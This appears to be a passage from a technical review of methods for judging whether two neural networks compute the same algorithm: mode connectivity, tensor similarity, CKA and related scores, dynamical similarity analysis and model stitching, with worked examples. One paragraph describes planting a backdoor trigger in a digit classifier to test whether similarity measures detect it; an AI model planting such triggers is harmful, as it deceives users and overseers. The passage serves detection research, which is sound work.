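HANS worked because its designers had guessed which shortcut to look for. Another approach, which needs no such guess, blends the weights of two networks and measures how well the blends perform on ordinary data. This test is not purely behavioural, because it requires the weights, but it uses them only to build new networks whose behaviour can be compared with the originals'.

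Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two networks' weights, listed in the same order. The blends lie on the straight line αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, where α runs from 0 to 1. If L is the loss, the barrier height is

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))].

This is the most by which a blend's loss exceeds the corresponding average of the two networks' own losses. Two networks have linear mode connectivity if there is no barrier between them. (A mode here is a low-loss setting of the weights.)

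Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, applied this idea to McCoy and colleagues' 100 BERTs. They took the five best and five worst networks on the word-overlap part of HANS and blended them in pairs. Blends of two good networks or two bad ones kept a low loss on ordinary MNLI examples. The loss rose between a good and a bad network, so there was a barrier even on data where the original networks performed almost equally well.

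To group all the networks, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. For example, if the loss goes 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 1.0 at equal steps, the barrier height is zero because no blend is worse than the ends, but the convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 between the two dips. Clustering by this gap gave two groups, and a network's position relative to them predicted its HANS score better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises around the trained weights, and some researchers had linked it to generalisation.

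Both groups used shortcuts, but the larger group's shortcut required some sensitivity to grammar. Networks in that group tended to assume that a sentence implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, for example, that "if the artist slept, the actor ran" implies that the artist slept. The smaller group relied on which words appeared, regardless of their order. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups among networks that judge whether two questions are paraphrases. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, networks outside the main group were extremely rare.

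It is unclear how sharp the division is. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) treats the split by HANS score and the split by connectivity as essentially the same. Juneja and colleagues describe a more gradual relation, in which members of the good group behave a little more like the bad group the closer they are to the boundary. On the paraphrase task, networks near the middle of either group moved further into it as training continued, so unfinished training alone does not explain the difference. However, the straight-line distance between two networks' weights behaved much like the convexity gap, so the groups may reflect how far apart the runs ended up in weight space as much as the barriers between them.

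### Barriers between copies of one network

Reordering a network's neurons can create a barrier on its own. The small network from earlier has hidden neurons ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) and output 3h₁ + h₂. Averaging its weights with those of a copy whose hidden neurons are swapped gives each hidden neuron input weights of (0, 0), the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both neurons then output zero for every input, and so does the network. At a = 5 and b = 2, the network and its reordered copy both output 9, while the blend outputs 0.

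Researchers therefore try to align the neurons before blending. Juneja and colleagues did this within each attention head (one of the parallel units of an attention layer) and found that the neurons matched best in their original order. This is plausible because the BERTs were fine-tuned from the same starting weights. Reordering is thus an unlikely explanation for the barriers they found, although they note that their search may have missed a better alignment.

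Earlier work on image classifiers suggested that standard training nearly always ends in the same low-loss region once the networks are aligned. Juneja and colleagues doubt that this holds for language tasks. They suggest that image classifiers may need only local textures and curves, whereas grammatical structure spans a whole sentence.

### Mechanisms as shared invariances

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, also found barriers between image classifiers that relied on different parts of the image. They describe each image by independent attributes, such as the shape of the object and the background. A network is invariant to an attribute if changing that attribute doesn't increase the network's loss. They call two networks mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes.

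To produce networks that differ in this sense, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, placing it in a position that indicated the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. No straight path of low loss joined the two kinds of network, even after the researchers aligned their neurons, but they easily found a curved one. With enough spare weights, some continuous low-loss path always exists, however different the mechanisms, so only the absence of a straight path could be informative.

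Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two networks can't be joined by a straight low-loss path, even after accounting for symmetries, they are mechanistically dissimilar. They proved this for a simplified case with one hidden layer, then tested it by taking networks that had learned to use the box and fine-tuning them on images without it. At low and medium learning rates (small and moderate changes to the weights at each step), the fine-tuned networks generally stayed linearly connected to the originals and kept relying on the box. At a high learning rate, a barrier appeared and the networks became invariant to the box.

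The researchers also tried to change a network's mechanism by raising the loss on the line between its old and new weights, which creates a barrier. Their method separately pushes the network to represent images the same way with and without the box. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate. In both cases, they first trained the network on data in which 60% of the images had boxes, then on 2,500 images without them.

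| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | With a deliberate barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position that matches the class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Matching box, photograph replaced at random | 83.4% | 8.75% |

On images without a box, the two networks score nearly the same. In the last row, where only the box indicates the "correct" class, the network given ordinary fine-tuning still scores 83.4%, while the other falls to about chance. Half of the method directly trains the network to ignore the box, which weakens the experiment's support for the conjecture. Lubana and colleagues report that both halves were important to the result.

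The conjecture doesn't work in reverse, as they acknowledge. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training and the correct output is their shared value. One network outputs x₁ and another outputs x₂. Every blend αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ is also correct, so there is no barrier, but the networks depend on different inputs and would give different outputs whenever x₁ and x₂ differed.

Even where the conjecture holds, its notion of a mechanism is coarser than an algorithm, because it covers which attributes of the input affect the output but not the steps in between. The Clock and the Pizza would count as mechanistically similar. Both depend on both numbers, so a perfectly accurate network of either kind loses accuracy if someone changes one number but keeps the expected answer the same.

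### Symmetries beyond reordering

Recent work on transformers suggests that symmetries other than neuron reordering matter more for mode connectivity than Lubana and colleagues expected. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) extended the search to rotations and other invertible changes of a layer's coordinates that leave the network's output unchanged. They report the first straight paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained GPT-2 language models, and between independently trained Vision Transformers, which classify images. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) says more generally that linear connectivity typically fails between raw weights but often appears after researchers account for symmetries.

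The evidence a barrier provides therefore depends on which symmetries researchers have tried to remove. Juneja et al. and Lubana et al. checked reorderings, so a wider search might lower some of their barriers. It wouldn't change the behavioural differences that provide most of the evidence in both studies, because those were measured separately, on HANS and on the altered images.

### Comparing functions over all inputs

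Every test so far depends on a choice of inputs, but tensor similarity compares two functions directly from the networks' weights. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) developed it in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* for networks that multiply quantities together instead of applying ReLU or a similar function, as ordinary networks do. These networks are built from bilinear layers. A bilinear layer computes two sets of weighted sums of its inputs, multiplies them pairwise, and takes weighted sums of the products. Its output is a polynomial in the inputs, and stacking such layers gives a polynomial of higher degree.

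Two polynomials are equal everywhere exactly when their coefficients match, which makes it possible to compare the functions without running them. The coefficients form a tensor, an array of numbers with several indices. The array can contain differences that don't affect the output, because x₁x₂ and x₂x₁ occupy separate places in it, so the method first averages over such reorderings. It then calculates a cosine similarity between the two arrays. The entries are weighted so that the result reflects how well the outputs f(x) and g(x) match over random inputs:

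sim(f, g) = E[f(x) · g(x)] / √(E[|f(x)|²] · E[|g(x)|²])

Here E is the average over inputs x whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution. The network that outputs x₁ and the one that outputs x₂ have no loss barrier between them, but their tensor similarity is 0 because x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a network to read house numbers, then added a backdoor, a hidden rule that made it answer 9 whenever a small black diamond appeared in the corner. The backdoor worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was still 81%. They saved copies of the network throughout training and measured how much more similar copies were when they came from the same side of the change than when they came from opposite sides. This gap was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for a direct comparison of weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity. The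 gap was 0.62 for outputs on images with the diamond, but that comparison requires already knowing the trigger.

They also trained a single bilinear layer on modular addition. After its accuracy on new pairs jumped to 100%, the function kept changing as the network settled on particular frequencies. The tensor similarity between successive copies showed this change, which accuracy could not have revealed. But all their experiments compare stages of one network's training, so they don't show how the measure behaves on two networks trained separately.

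The drawback of covering all inputs is that most random inputs are meaningless. Under a forum post about the work, also called *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, a reader objected that for language models, much of the measured dissimilarity would come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that a user could instead weight the inputs to match a dataset of interest. That weighting would bring back some of the dependence on data that the method was meant to remove.

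### Two algorithms for one function

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe tensor similarity as verifying that two sub-networks carry out identical internal logic. They prove that the score is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The proof does not show that the networks compute these functions by the same steps.

Multiplication gives a counterexample to the broader description. One bilinear layer could compute x₁x₂ directly. Another could square the sum and the difference of the inputs and use the identity

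x₁x₂ = (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4.

For 5 and 3, the direct layer gives 15, while the other computes 64/4 − 4/4 = 16 − 1 = 15. The intermediate quantities differ, so these are different algorithms in the sense used here. But when expanded, both layers give the same polynomial, and their tensor similarity is exactly 1. No measure of global functional equality can do better, because there is no difference in function for it to detect. (The theorem on tanh networks mentioned earlier has no counterpart for bilinear layers, as this example shows.)

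Tensor similarity can also be low for two variants of one algorithm. If the logits of two bilinear networks follow the Clock formula exactly, one with the circle k = 3 and the other with k = 5, their tensor similarity is 0, because waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over a full cycle. Both networks could still follow the Clock's steps, so a low score shows that the functions differ but doesn't show whether the steps do.

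The same calculation could be more informative if researchers applied it to parts of a network. The direct multiplier has one hidden product, x₁x₂, and the other network has two squares. Comparing these terms individually would show a difference that is not visible in the complete functions. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose a related next step, comparing individual paths through a deep network. That would mean comparing intermediate quantities, and researchers would have to decide which part of one network corresponds to which part of the other.

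## What do similarity scores between activations show?

A network's activations are the values it computes between input and output, so comparing them should reveal more about its algorithm than comparing outputs does. But the neurons of two networks rarely correspond one to one, so a similarity score has to ignore some differences between activations. Choosing a score therefore means deciding in advance which differences can't count as differences of algorithm.

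### Three scores and what they ignore

To compare two layers, one runs the same n inputs through both networks and records the activations in matrices X and Y, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. One then subtracts each column's mean. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing the results by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Its linear form, the most widely used, is

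CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly each neuron in one layer varies together with each neuron in the other. The denominator puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1.

Linear CKA is also the cosine similarity between the entries of XXᵀ and those of YYᵀ. The entries of XXᵀ are the dot products between the first network's activations for every pair of inputs, so they show which inputs that network represents similarly. Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, which includes reordering its neurons, leaves these dot products unchanged. Multiplying the whole layer by a constant only rescales them, so none of these changes affects CKA.

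Linear CKA is sensitive to the rescaling of a single neuron. The small ReLU network from the first section and its rescaled copy take the same steps, but if a − b follows a normal distribution, the linear CKA between their hidden layers is only about 0.90 (calculated here from the formula).

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, also builds a matrix of similarities between inputs for each network, then correlates the entries of the two matrices. If the similarities are dot products, RSA, like CKA, ignores rotations, reflections and overall scaling of the activations. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) notes that linear CKA is equivalent to a form of RSA under certain conditions.

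Procrustes distance treats the activations as two clouds of points. It rotates or reflects one cloud to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the squared gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over R of ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here R is a rotation or reflection, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions). Researchers often first rescale both clouds to length 1, so that d also ignores overall scale and runs from 0 for a perfect fit to 2.

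Older scores based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore many more differences between layers. CCA finds the weighted sums of neurons in one layer that correlate best with weighted sums in the other, so its basic versions give the same result after any invertible linear change to either layer. This is reasonable because the next layer can undo any such change, as in the linear networks described earlier.

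Kornblith and colleagues had two objections to scores like CCA, which stay the same under any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations. First, they proved that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the inputs' activations are linearly independent, every such score gives the same result whatever the layer contains. Second, training is sensitive to scale. Networks trained from different seeds develop similar directions of large variance, but a score that ignores stretching gives these no more weight than directions that barely vary. Someone who uses CCA therefore assumes that a linear change of coordinates never makes a different algorithm, while someone who uses CKA leaves open the possibility that stretching some directions might.

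To support CKA, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers with the same architecture from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another and checked whether it was in the same position. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and the best CCA variant 15.1%. On transformers, all the scores did reasonably well. But the test relies on the assumption that layers in the same position do the same work, so it doesn't show whether CKA would detect that two networks did the work differently.

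### The Clock and the Pizza, layer by layer

The steps are known for modular addition. The following calculation, which isn't from any of the papers, compares an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza over all pairs of inputs. Each uses one circle, with the same k. The Clock is assumed to finish adding the angles in its attention layer and to keep the result. The Procrustes distances are for clouds rescaled to length 1.

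| Stage | Clock | Pizza | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | E_a and E_b | E_a and E_b | 1 | 0 |
| After attention | (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) | (E_a + E_b)/2 | 0 | 2 |
| After the Pizza's nonlinear step | (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) | the same vector times \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| | 8/π² ≈ 0.81 | 0.20 |

The embeddings are identical, so their CKA is 1. After attention, the Pizza's midpoint is the sum of a part that depends only on a and a part that depends only on b. The Clock's cos w(a + b) is uncorrelated with both parts, because it averages to zero over all b for any fixed a, and over all a for any fixed b. The same is true of sin w(a + b), so the CKA after attention is 0.

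After the nonlinear step, the two vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, by the factor r = |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Because r is independent of a + b, the formula reduces to

CKA = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²) = (2/π)² / (1/2) = 8/π².

The means here are for angles spread evenly round the circle, but p = 59 also gives 0.81.

The same two algorithms therefore appear identical, unrelated or fairly similar, depending on the layer. Their CKA is 0 after attention, where their steps differ, but a 0 doesn't always indicate different steps. Two Clocks with different circles, say k = 3 and k = 5, have a CKA of 0 at every stage, including the embeddings. Two Clocks with five equally strong circles each, two of them in common, would score 2/5. In both cases the networks follow the same steps, yet they score lower than the Clock and the Pizza do after the nonlinear step. A linear CKA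 of 0 means only that no weighted sum of neurons in one layer correlates with any weighted sum in the other. It doesn't rule out a nonlinear relation, and the Pizza's midpoint does determine a + b unless the two numbers are exactly opposite each other.

### Do the scores follow differences in function?

Nobody knows in advance what steps a larger network follows, so researchers usually test similarity scores against behaviour instead. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposes that a good score should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and stay much the same under changes that don't (specificity).

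One test of specificity compared pairs of BERT models trained from different seeds, assuming that the seed should matter less than the layer. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations, did badly, placing the seventh layers of two models further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. CKA placed the two seventh layers closer together than the seventh layer was to the fourth or tenth layer of its own model, a gap of three layers. Procrustes distance needed a gap of four or five layers.

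To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with those of least variance, and trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to judge whether film reviews were positive. They counted a deletion as detectable once it changed a similarity score more than changing the random seed did.

| Score | Share of components deleted before detection | Classifier's accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
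|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the classifier had lost most of the information it could use before CKA detected the loss. CKA detected it late because its formula weights each direction by its variance. A network could keep an important intermediate quantity in a low-variance direction, where later layers can still use it, and CKA would hardly change if the quantity were missing.

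Ding and colleagues also used the 100 BERTs of McCoy and colleagues, which agree on ordinary sentence pairs but differ greatly on HANS. They took the network with the best accuracy on sentence pairs where the word-overlap shortcut fails, then measured how far the other networks' activations were from its own, using only ordinary sentence pairs. Across networks, the rank correlation between this distance and the gap in HANS accuracy averaged 0.57 for projection-weighted CCA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. The activations therefore gave some evidence of how the networks would behave on unusual pairs, which accuracy on ordinary pairs could not provide.

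This didn't carry over to BERTs that differed in both original training and fine-tuning. For these networks, no score's correlation exceeded 0.25 on a test with antonyms or 0.13 on a test with numbers. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied too little among the networks, or that two sources of randomness are harder to account for than one.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark that evaluates 24 scores with six tests, using 14 architectures and image, language and graph data. No score did well consistently. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

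The benchmark's shortcut test comes closest to comparing algorithms. Klabunde and colleagues trained groups of networks on data containing an artificial clue to the right answer, and varied how reliable the clue was from group to group. A good similarity score should rate networks from the same group as more similar than networks from different groups. On a scale where 1 means the groups are perfectly separated, linear CKA reached 1.00 for one image classifier, a ResNet, but only 0.38 for BERT on film reviews. The similarity scores that did best on BERT compare which inputs are nearest neighbours in each network, and they reached 0.64.

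Even ignoring overall scale can change the outcome. Another test used groups of BERTs trained on labels randomised to different degrees. Procrustes distance separated the groups with a score of 0.49 when the sets of activations were first rescaled to the same overall size, and 0.86 when they were not.

Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that their tests examine only the last hidden layer, where the Clock and the Pizza have already become similar. A score could therefore do well on the whole benchmark and still fail to distinguish two algorithms that produce the same answer.

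### Changing the score but not the answers

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily the score can change while a network's answers stay the same. They took a set of activations and made a copy in which some points stayed where they were while the rest moved a distance c in one direction. As c grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

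(ρ/(1 − ρ)) · (‖m‖² / average ‖x‖²) · √D.

Here ρ is the share of points that stayed, m is their mean, and the average is over all points x in the original set. D is an effective number of dimensions, which is small when a few directions account for most of the variance.

The limit can be tiny even if only one point has moved relative to the others, in which case ρ = 1/n. For example, with 10,000 inputs, an effective dimension of 25, and an outlier that originally had a typical length, the limit is about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 points keep exactly the same arrangement. The movement doesn't affect the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift.

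In an image classifier, shifting the activations for one class in a direction that kept the classes separable moved the CKA similarity between the original and shifted activations towards 0. One linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy. Shifting a single image's activation also lowered CKA greatly, but the shift had to be larger.

Davari and colleagues then retrained a classifier to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its own layers. Its accuracy was 85.9% before retraining, 85.5% after they pushed all the layers towards high similarity, and 85.4% after they pushed them towards low similarity. They also made the grid of scores between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy of at least 85.3%. In the last hidden layer of the high-similarity network, some points from a single class had moved far from the rest, much as in the theorem.

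High scores can be misleading too. Three networks, one trained normally, one trained on random labels and one untrained, had fairly high CKA between their early layers, although their filters (the small patterns of weights they apply to an image) looked drastically different.

The retraining experiment compares layers within one network, and it preserves the network's answers but may change the steps that produce them. It also uses deliberate optimisation, and Davari and colleagues say that the transformations that cause problems may never occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when the training procedure is unknown, and recommend using several scores together.

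### What a task leaves undetermined

Braun and colleagues worked out exactly how much a task determines about the hidden layer of a two-layer linear network. The elephant described earlier was one result of this freedom. Suppose X now holds the inputs as columns, and H = W₁X holds the hidden activations. HᵀH is then the matrix of dot products between inputs that RSA compares. The smallest linear map that fits the training data as well as possible can be factored as USVᵀ, where V gives the input directions relevant to the task, S their strengths, and U the output directions. In every network that achieves the lowest possible error, the hidden activations have the form

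H = Q√S VᵀX + (a contribution from irrelevant input directions).

Q can be any matrix that keeps the relevant directions distinct. The similarity matrix HᵀH contains QᵀQ, which the task doesn't determine, so Braun and colleagues call such representations task-agnostic.

The freedom disappears if the network also has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. Q must then be a rotation or reflection, possibly into a larger space, so QᵀQ is the identity matrix. The irrelevant contribution vanishes as well, leaving

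HᵀH = XᵀVSVᵀX.

Everything on the right comes from the training data. Networks of this kind may have different activations, but they all have the same similarity matrix, which Braun and colleagues call task-specific.

A network that copies two numbers can multiply the first by t in its first layer and by 1/t in its second, leaving the other number unchanged. The output is correct for every t except 0, but the hidden activations for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have squared lengths t² and 1, so the similarity matrix depends on t. The sum of squared weights is t² + 1/t² + 2, which is smallest when t is 1 or −1, and both values give the same similarity matrix.

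Braun and colleagues simulated networks whose weights drifted among optimal solutions. When at least one network was task-agnostic, the correlation from representational similarity analysis (RSA) varied unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The correlation stayed constant between task-specific networks. A second kind of task-specific network, which minimises the hidden activations together with the output weights, has a different similarity matrix, so comparing the two kinds gave an imperfect match even when they computed the same function. How well linear regression predicted one network's activations from the other's also depended mainly on the kind of solution rather than on whether the functions matched.

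Training networks to be robust to noise in their weights pushes them towards task-specific representations. With suitably scaled noise, the expected loss grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², and minimising this sum fixes the similarity matrix. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise don't have this effect, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, and different hidden layers can give the same product. Training that favours small weights could have an effect similar to that of weight noise. RSA is therefore easier to interpret when both networks come from training of either kind, although changing the second layer can still change what a network computes without altering its hidden activations.

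ReLU networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained one with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, then altered it in ways that left its output exactly the same. One alteration adds neurons with arbitrary input weights and zero output weights. These neurons play no part in computing the network's output, but they still contribute to the similarity matrix. If enough were added, a similarity score would mostly depend on them.

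### Geometry and dynamics in recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds its state back into itself at each time step, so its algorithm depends on how the state moves as well as on which states it visits. Researchers often describe this movement using fixed points, which are states that stay the same from one step to the next. For example, a network that has to remember whether the last pulse was up or down could have one stable fixed point for each memory, and pulses could move the state between them.

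*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared recurrent architectures on three tasks: storing bits, producing sine waves and accumulating evidence according to context. CKA and a CCA variant both grouped the networks by architecture, but the networks shared much of their fixed-point structure. If the algorithm lies in how the state moves between fixed points, these scores separated networks that used variants of the same algorithm.

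Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced dynamical similarity analysis in 2023 to compare directly how networks' states change over time. The method fits each network with a linear operator, a matrix that predicts the next state from the current one and its recent history. It then aligns the operators with a modified Procrustes procedure. The final score can be the cosine similarity of the aligned operators or a distance between their eigenvalues (*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds*, 2026). The eigenvalues describe how fast the state grows, shrinks or rotates.

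A small example, again calculated here, shows that this doesn't remove the need to choose what to ignore. One network's state moves round a circle, a quarter turn per step. Another's does the same, but its first coordinate is three times as large, so the state follows an ellipse. Linear CKA between the two sets of states is 0.78. The operators are

A = [0, −1; 1, 0] and B = [0, −3; 1/3, 0],

with a semicolon separating the rows. No rotation or reflection turns one into the other, and their best cosine similarity is also 0.78. Their eigenvalues are the same, i and −i, so the eigenvalue distance is 0. The cosine version treats the stretch as a difference in dynamics, whereas the eigenvalue version ignores it.

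Later work extends the method. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) applies it to dynamics that recurrent networks build up from parts, and *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) describes a faster version. *Beyond DSA* (2026) deals with conjugacy, a standard notion of sameness for dynamical systems. Two systems that update their states by F and G are conjugate if an invertible map h satisfies h(F(x)) = G(h(x)) for every state x. Updating a state with F and then translating it with h gives the same result as translating it first and then updating with G. The circle and the ellipse are conjugate, with h multiplying the first coordinate by three. If h can also bend and twist the space, many more pairs of systems count as the same.

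## What follows when parts of two networks can be stitched together?

A similarity score such as CKA compares activations but doesn't measure how later layers use them. Model stitching tests whether they can be used by feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs well, those layers can use what the first network computed.

### The procedure

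Stitching starts from two trained networks, a sender and a receiver, whose weights stay frozen throughout. The experimenter cuts each at a chosen layer, keeps the sender's early layers and the receiver's late layers, and joins them with a small trainable map, the stitch. If R stands for the sender's early layers, T for the receiver's late layers and L for the loss (or error rate), the stitching penalty is

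penalty = min over s in S of L(T ∘ s ∘ R) − L(receiver).

Here T ∘ s ∘ R means applying R, then the stitch s, then T, and S is the set of maps the experimenter allows. Researchers train the stitch on training data and measure the penalty on test data. The penalty is zero when the rescaled ReLU network from the first section is stitched to the original, because a linear stitch can halve the doubled neuron.

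Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced stitching to find out whether two image classifiers capture the same visual information. They noted that the map has to be simple. If no two images produce the same activations in the sender, an unrestricted map can always work by reconstructing the image and running the receiver's early layers on it.

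Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, applied the method much more widely. For several architectures, they trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers from different random weights and stitched them at every layer. In convolutional networks, the stitch applied the same linear map at every position in the image, with a rescaling and shift before and after. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, they also stitched networks that had learned their features without labels into a network trained with labels, which raised the error by up to 5 points. In a similar comparison on CIFAR-10, the error rose by at most 3 points, although CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers.

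Stitching can also improve a network, which makes the penalty negative. For example, a network trained on 10,000 images improved when its early layers were replaced with ones trained on 25,000. A symmetric score like CKA could have shown only that the layers differed. Bansal and colleagues concluded that independently trained networks of the same design have essentially equivalent internal representations.

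*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues, 2021) compared two ways of fitting the stitch. Direct matching uses least squares to bring the stitch's output as close as possible to the receiver's own activations. Task-loss matching trains the stitch to reduce the loss on the receiver's final output, whatever activations result. Between two copies of a 20-layer ResNet trained from different random weights, task-loss matching kept nearly all the receiver's accuracy at most layers and 80% of it at the worst layer. Direct matching worked at many layers but failed badly at several others.

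A stitch can preserve accuracy even if the activations it produces don't resemble the ones the receiving network normally gets. Csiszárik and colleagues stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and trained the stitch to lower the CKA similarity between its input and output while preserving accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed, but CKA fell below 0.7, compared with an average of 0.92 for stitches between separately trained ResNets.

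### Stitching the Clock to the Pizza

The following calculation, which isn't from any of the papers, shows how much "can use" can differ from "computes in the same way". It compares an ideal Clock and an ideal Pizza with the same single circle and p = 59. The table gives the share of variance that the best map recovers over all input pairs. The midpoint is half the sum of the embeddings, and the angle sum is the Clock's point (cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)).

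| From | To | Best linear map | Best map of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both embeddings | Midpoint | 100% | 100% |
| Midpoint | Both embeddings | 50% | 50% |
| Midpoint | Angle sum | 0% | 100% |
| Angle sum | Midpoint | 0% | 0% |

A linear map can compute the midpoint from the embeddings E_a and E_b by adding them and halving the sum. The best linear estimate of either embedding from the midpoint is the midpoint itself. The error is half the difference between the embeddings, and its average squared length is 1/2, compared with 1 for an embedding. Nonlinear maps do no better, because (a, b) and (b, a) have the same midpoint.

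No linear map can recover any of the angle sum from the midpoint, because the two are uncorrelated. For p = 59, a nonlinear map can recover it exactly by doubling the midpoint's angle and scaling the result to length 1. But near the centre a tiny movement of the midpoint changes the answer, so a small trained map would only come close. For example, the map (x, y) → (x² − y², 2xy) doubles the angle without correcting the length, and recovers two thirds of the angle sum's variance after the best rescaling.

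The last row is 0% because the midpoints for any one answer lie on both sides of the centre and average to zero. Direct matching from the Clock to the Pizza would therefore fail completely. Yet a very simple stitch gives perfect accuracy:

(cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) → ½ · [(cos w(a + b), sin w(a + b)) + (1, 0)].

Since (1, 0) is the embedding of 0, the result is the midpoint between the points for a + b and 0. For 40 and 30, the Clock supplies the point for 11, the stitch turns it into the midpoint between the points for 11 and 0, and the Pizza's later layers correctly answer 11. The Clock never averaged the embeddings of 40 and 30, yet the stitched network loses no accuracy, because the Clock has already computed the sum and the Pizza's later layers only have to add 0.

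A linear stitch from the Pizza to the Clock gets at most about half the pairs right, even if it can add a constant. In the Pizza, each answer has midpoints on both sides of the centre, but the Clock's later layers give that answer only in one narrow wedge. If the stitch sent midpoints from both sides into that wedge, the image of the centre would lie between them, in the same wedge. The centre has only one image, so this can happen for at most one of the 59 answers. For the others, the stitch can be right on only one side of the centre.

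Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found something similar in small ResNets, where late layers of a sender often stitched well into much earlier layers of a receiver. The researchers suggest that the stitch produces representations that differ from the receiver's usual ones but happen to give similar results.

### How much work does the stitch do?

The result of a stitching test depends on which maps are allowed. No linear stitch from the Clock to the Pizza gets every pair right without the added constant. With a flexible enough nonlinear stitch, the Pizza also stitches into the Clock, but a stitch with more capacity can do computation that is part of neither network.

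Bansal and colleagues show that if one retrains all the layers after the cut, the combined network can perform well even with an untrained sender, so its accuracy can't distinguish trained early layers from random ones. With their simple stitch, the penalty for using an untrained sender was high at late layers but low at early ones. A good stitch at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that training produced similar features. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes using a randomly initialised sender to measure unwanted learning by the stitch.

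Stitching a network to itself is another useful control, since any gain must come from the stitch. Failed stitches also need a check, because a high penalty may mean only that training didn't find a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 stitches from random starting points and 50 from the least-squares solution. Some of the random starts got stuck at poor accuracy, while the least-squares starts did consistently well.

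### Stitching networks that use different information

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built networks that they knew relied on different information. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on several versions of the images. One network learned from digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape was useful. Another learned from plain colours with no digits. They then trained and tested stitches on images where each digit always had its own colour, so either shape or colour was enough to classify them.

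The digit network alone scored 97.8% on these images. With the early layers of the colour network stitched in, it scored 99.9%. This doesn't prove that the colour network passed on only colour, because early layers can let shapes through even if the network never learned to use them. The stitch itself also improves accuracy, since stitching the digit network to itself raised its score to 99.5%.

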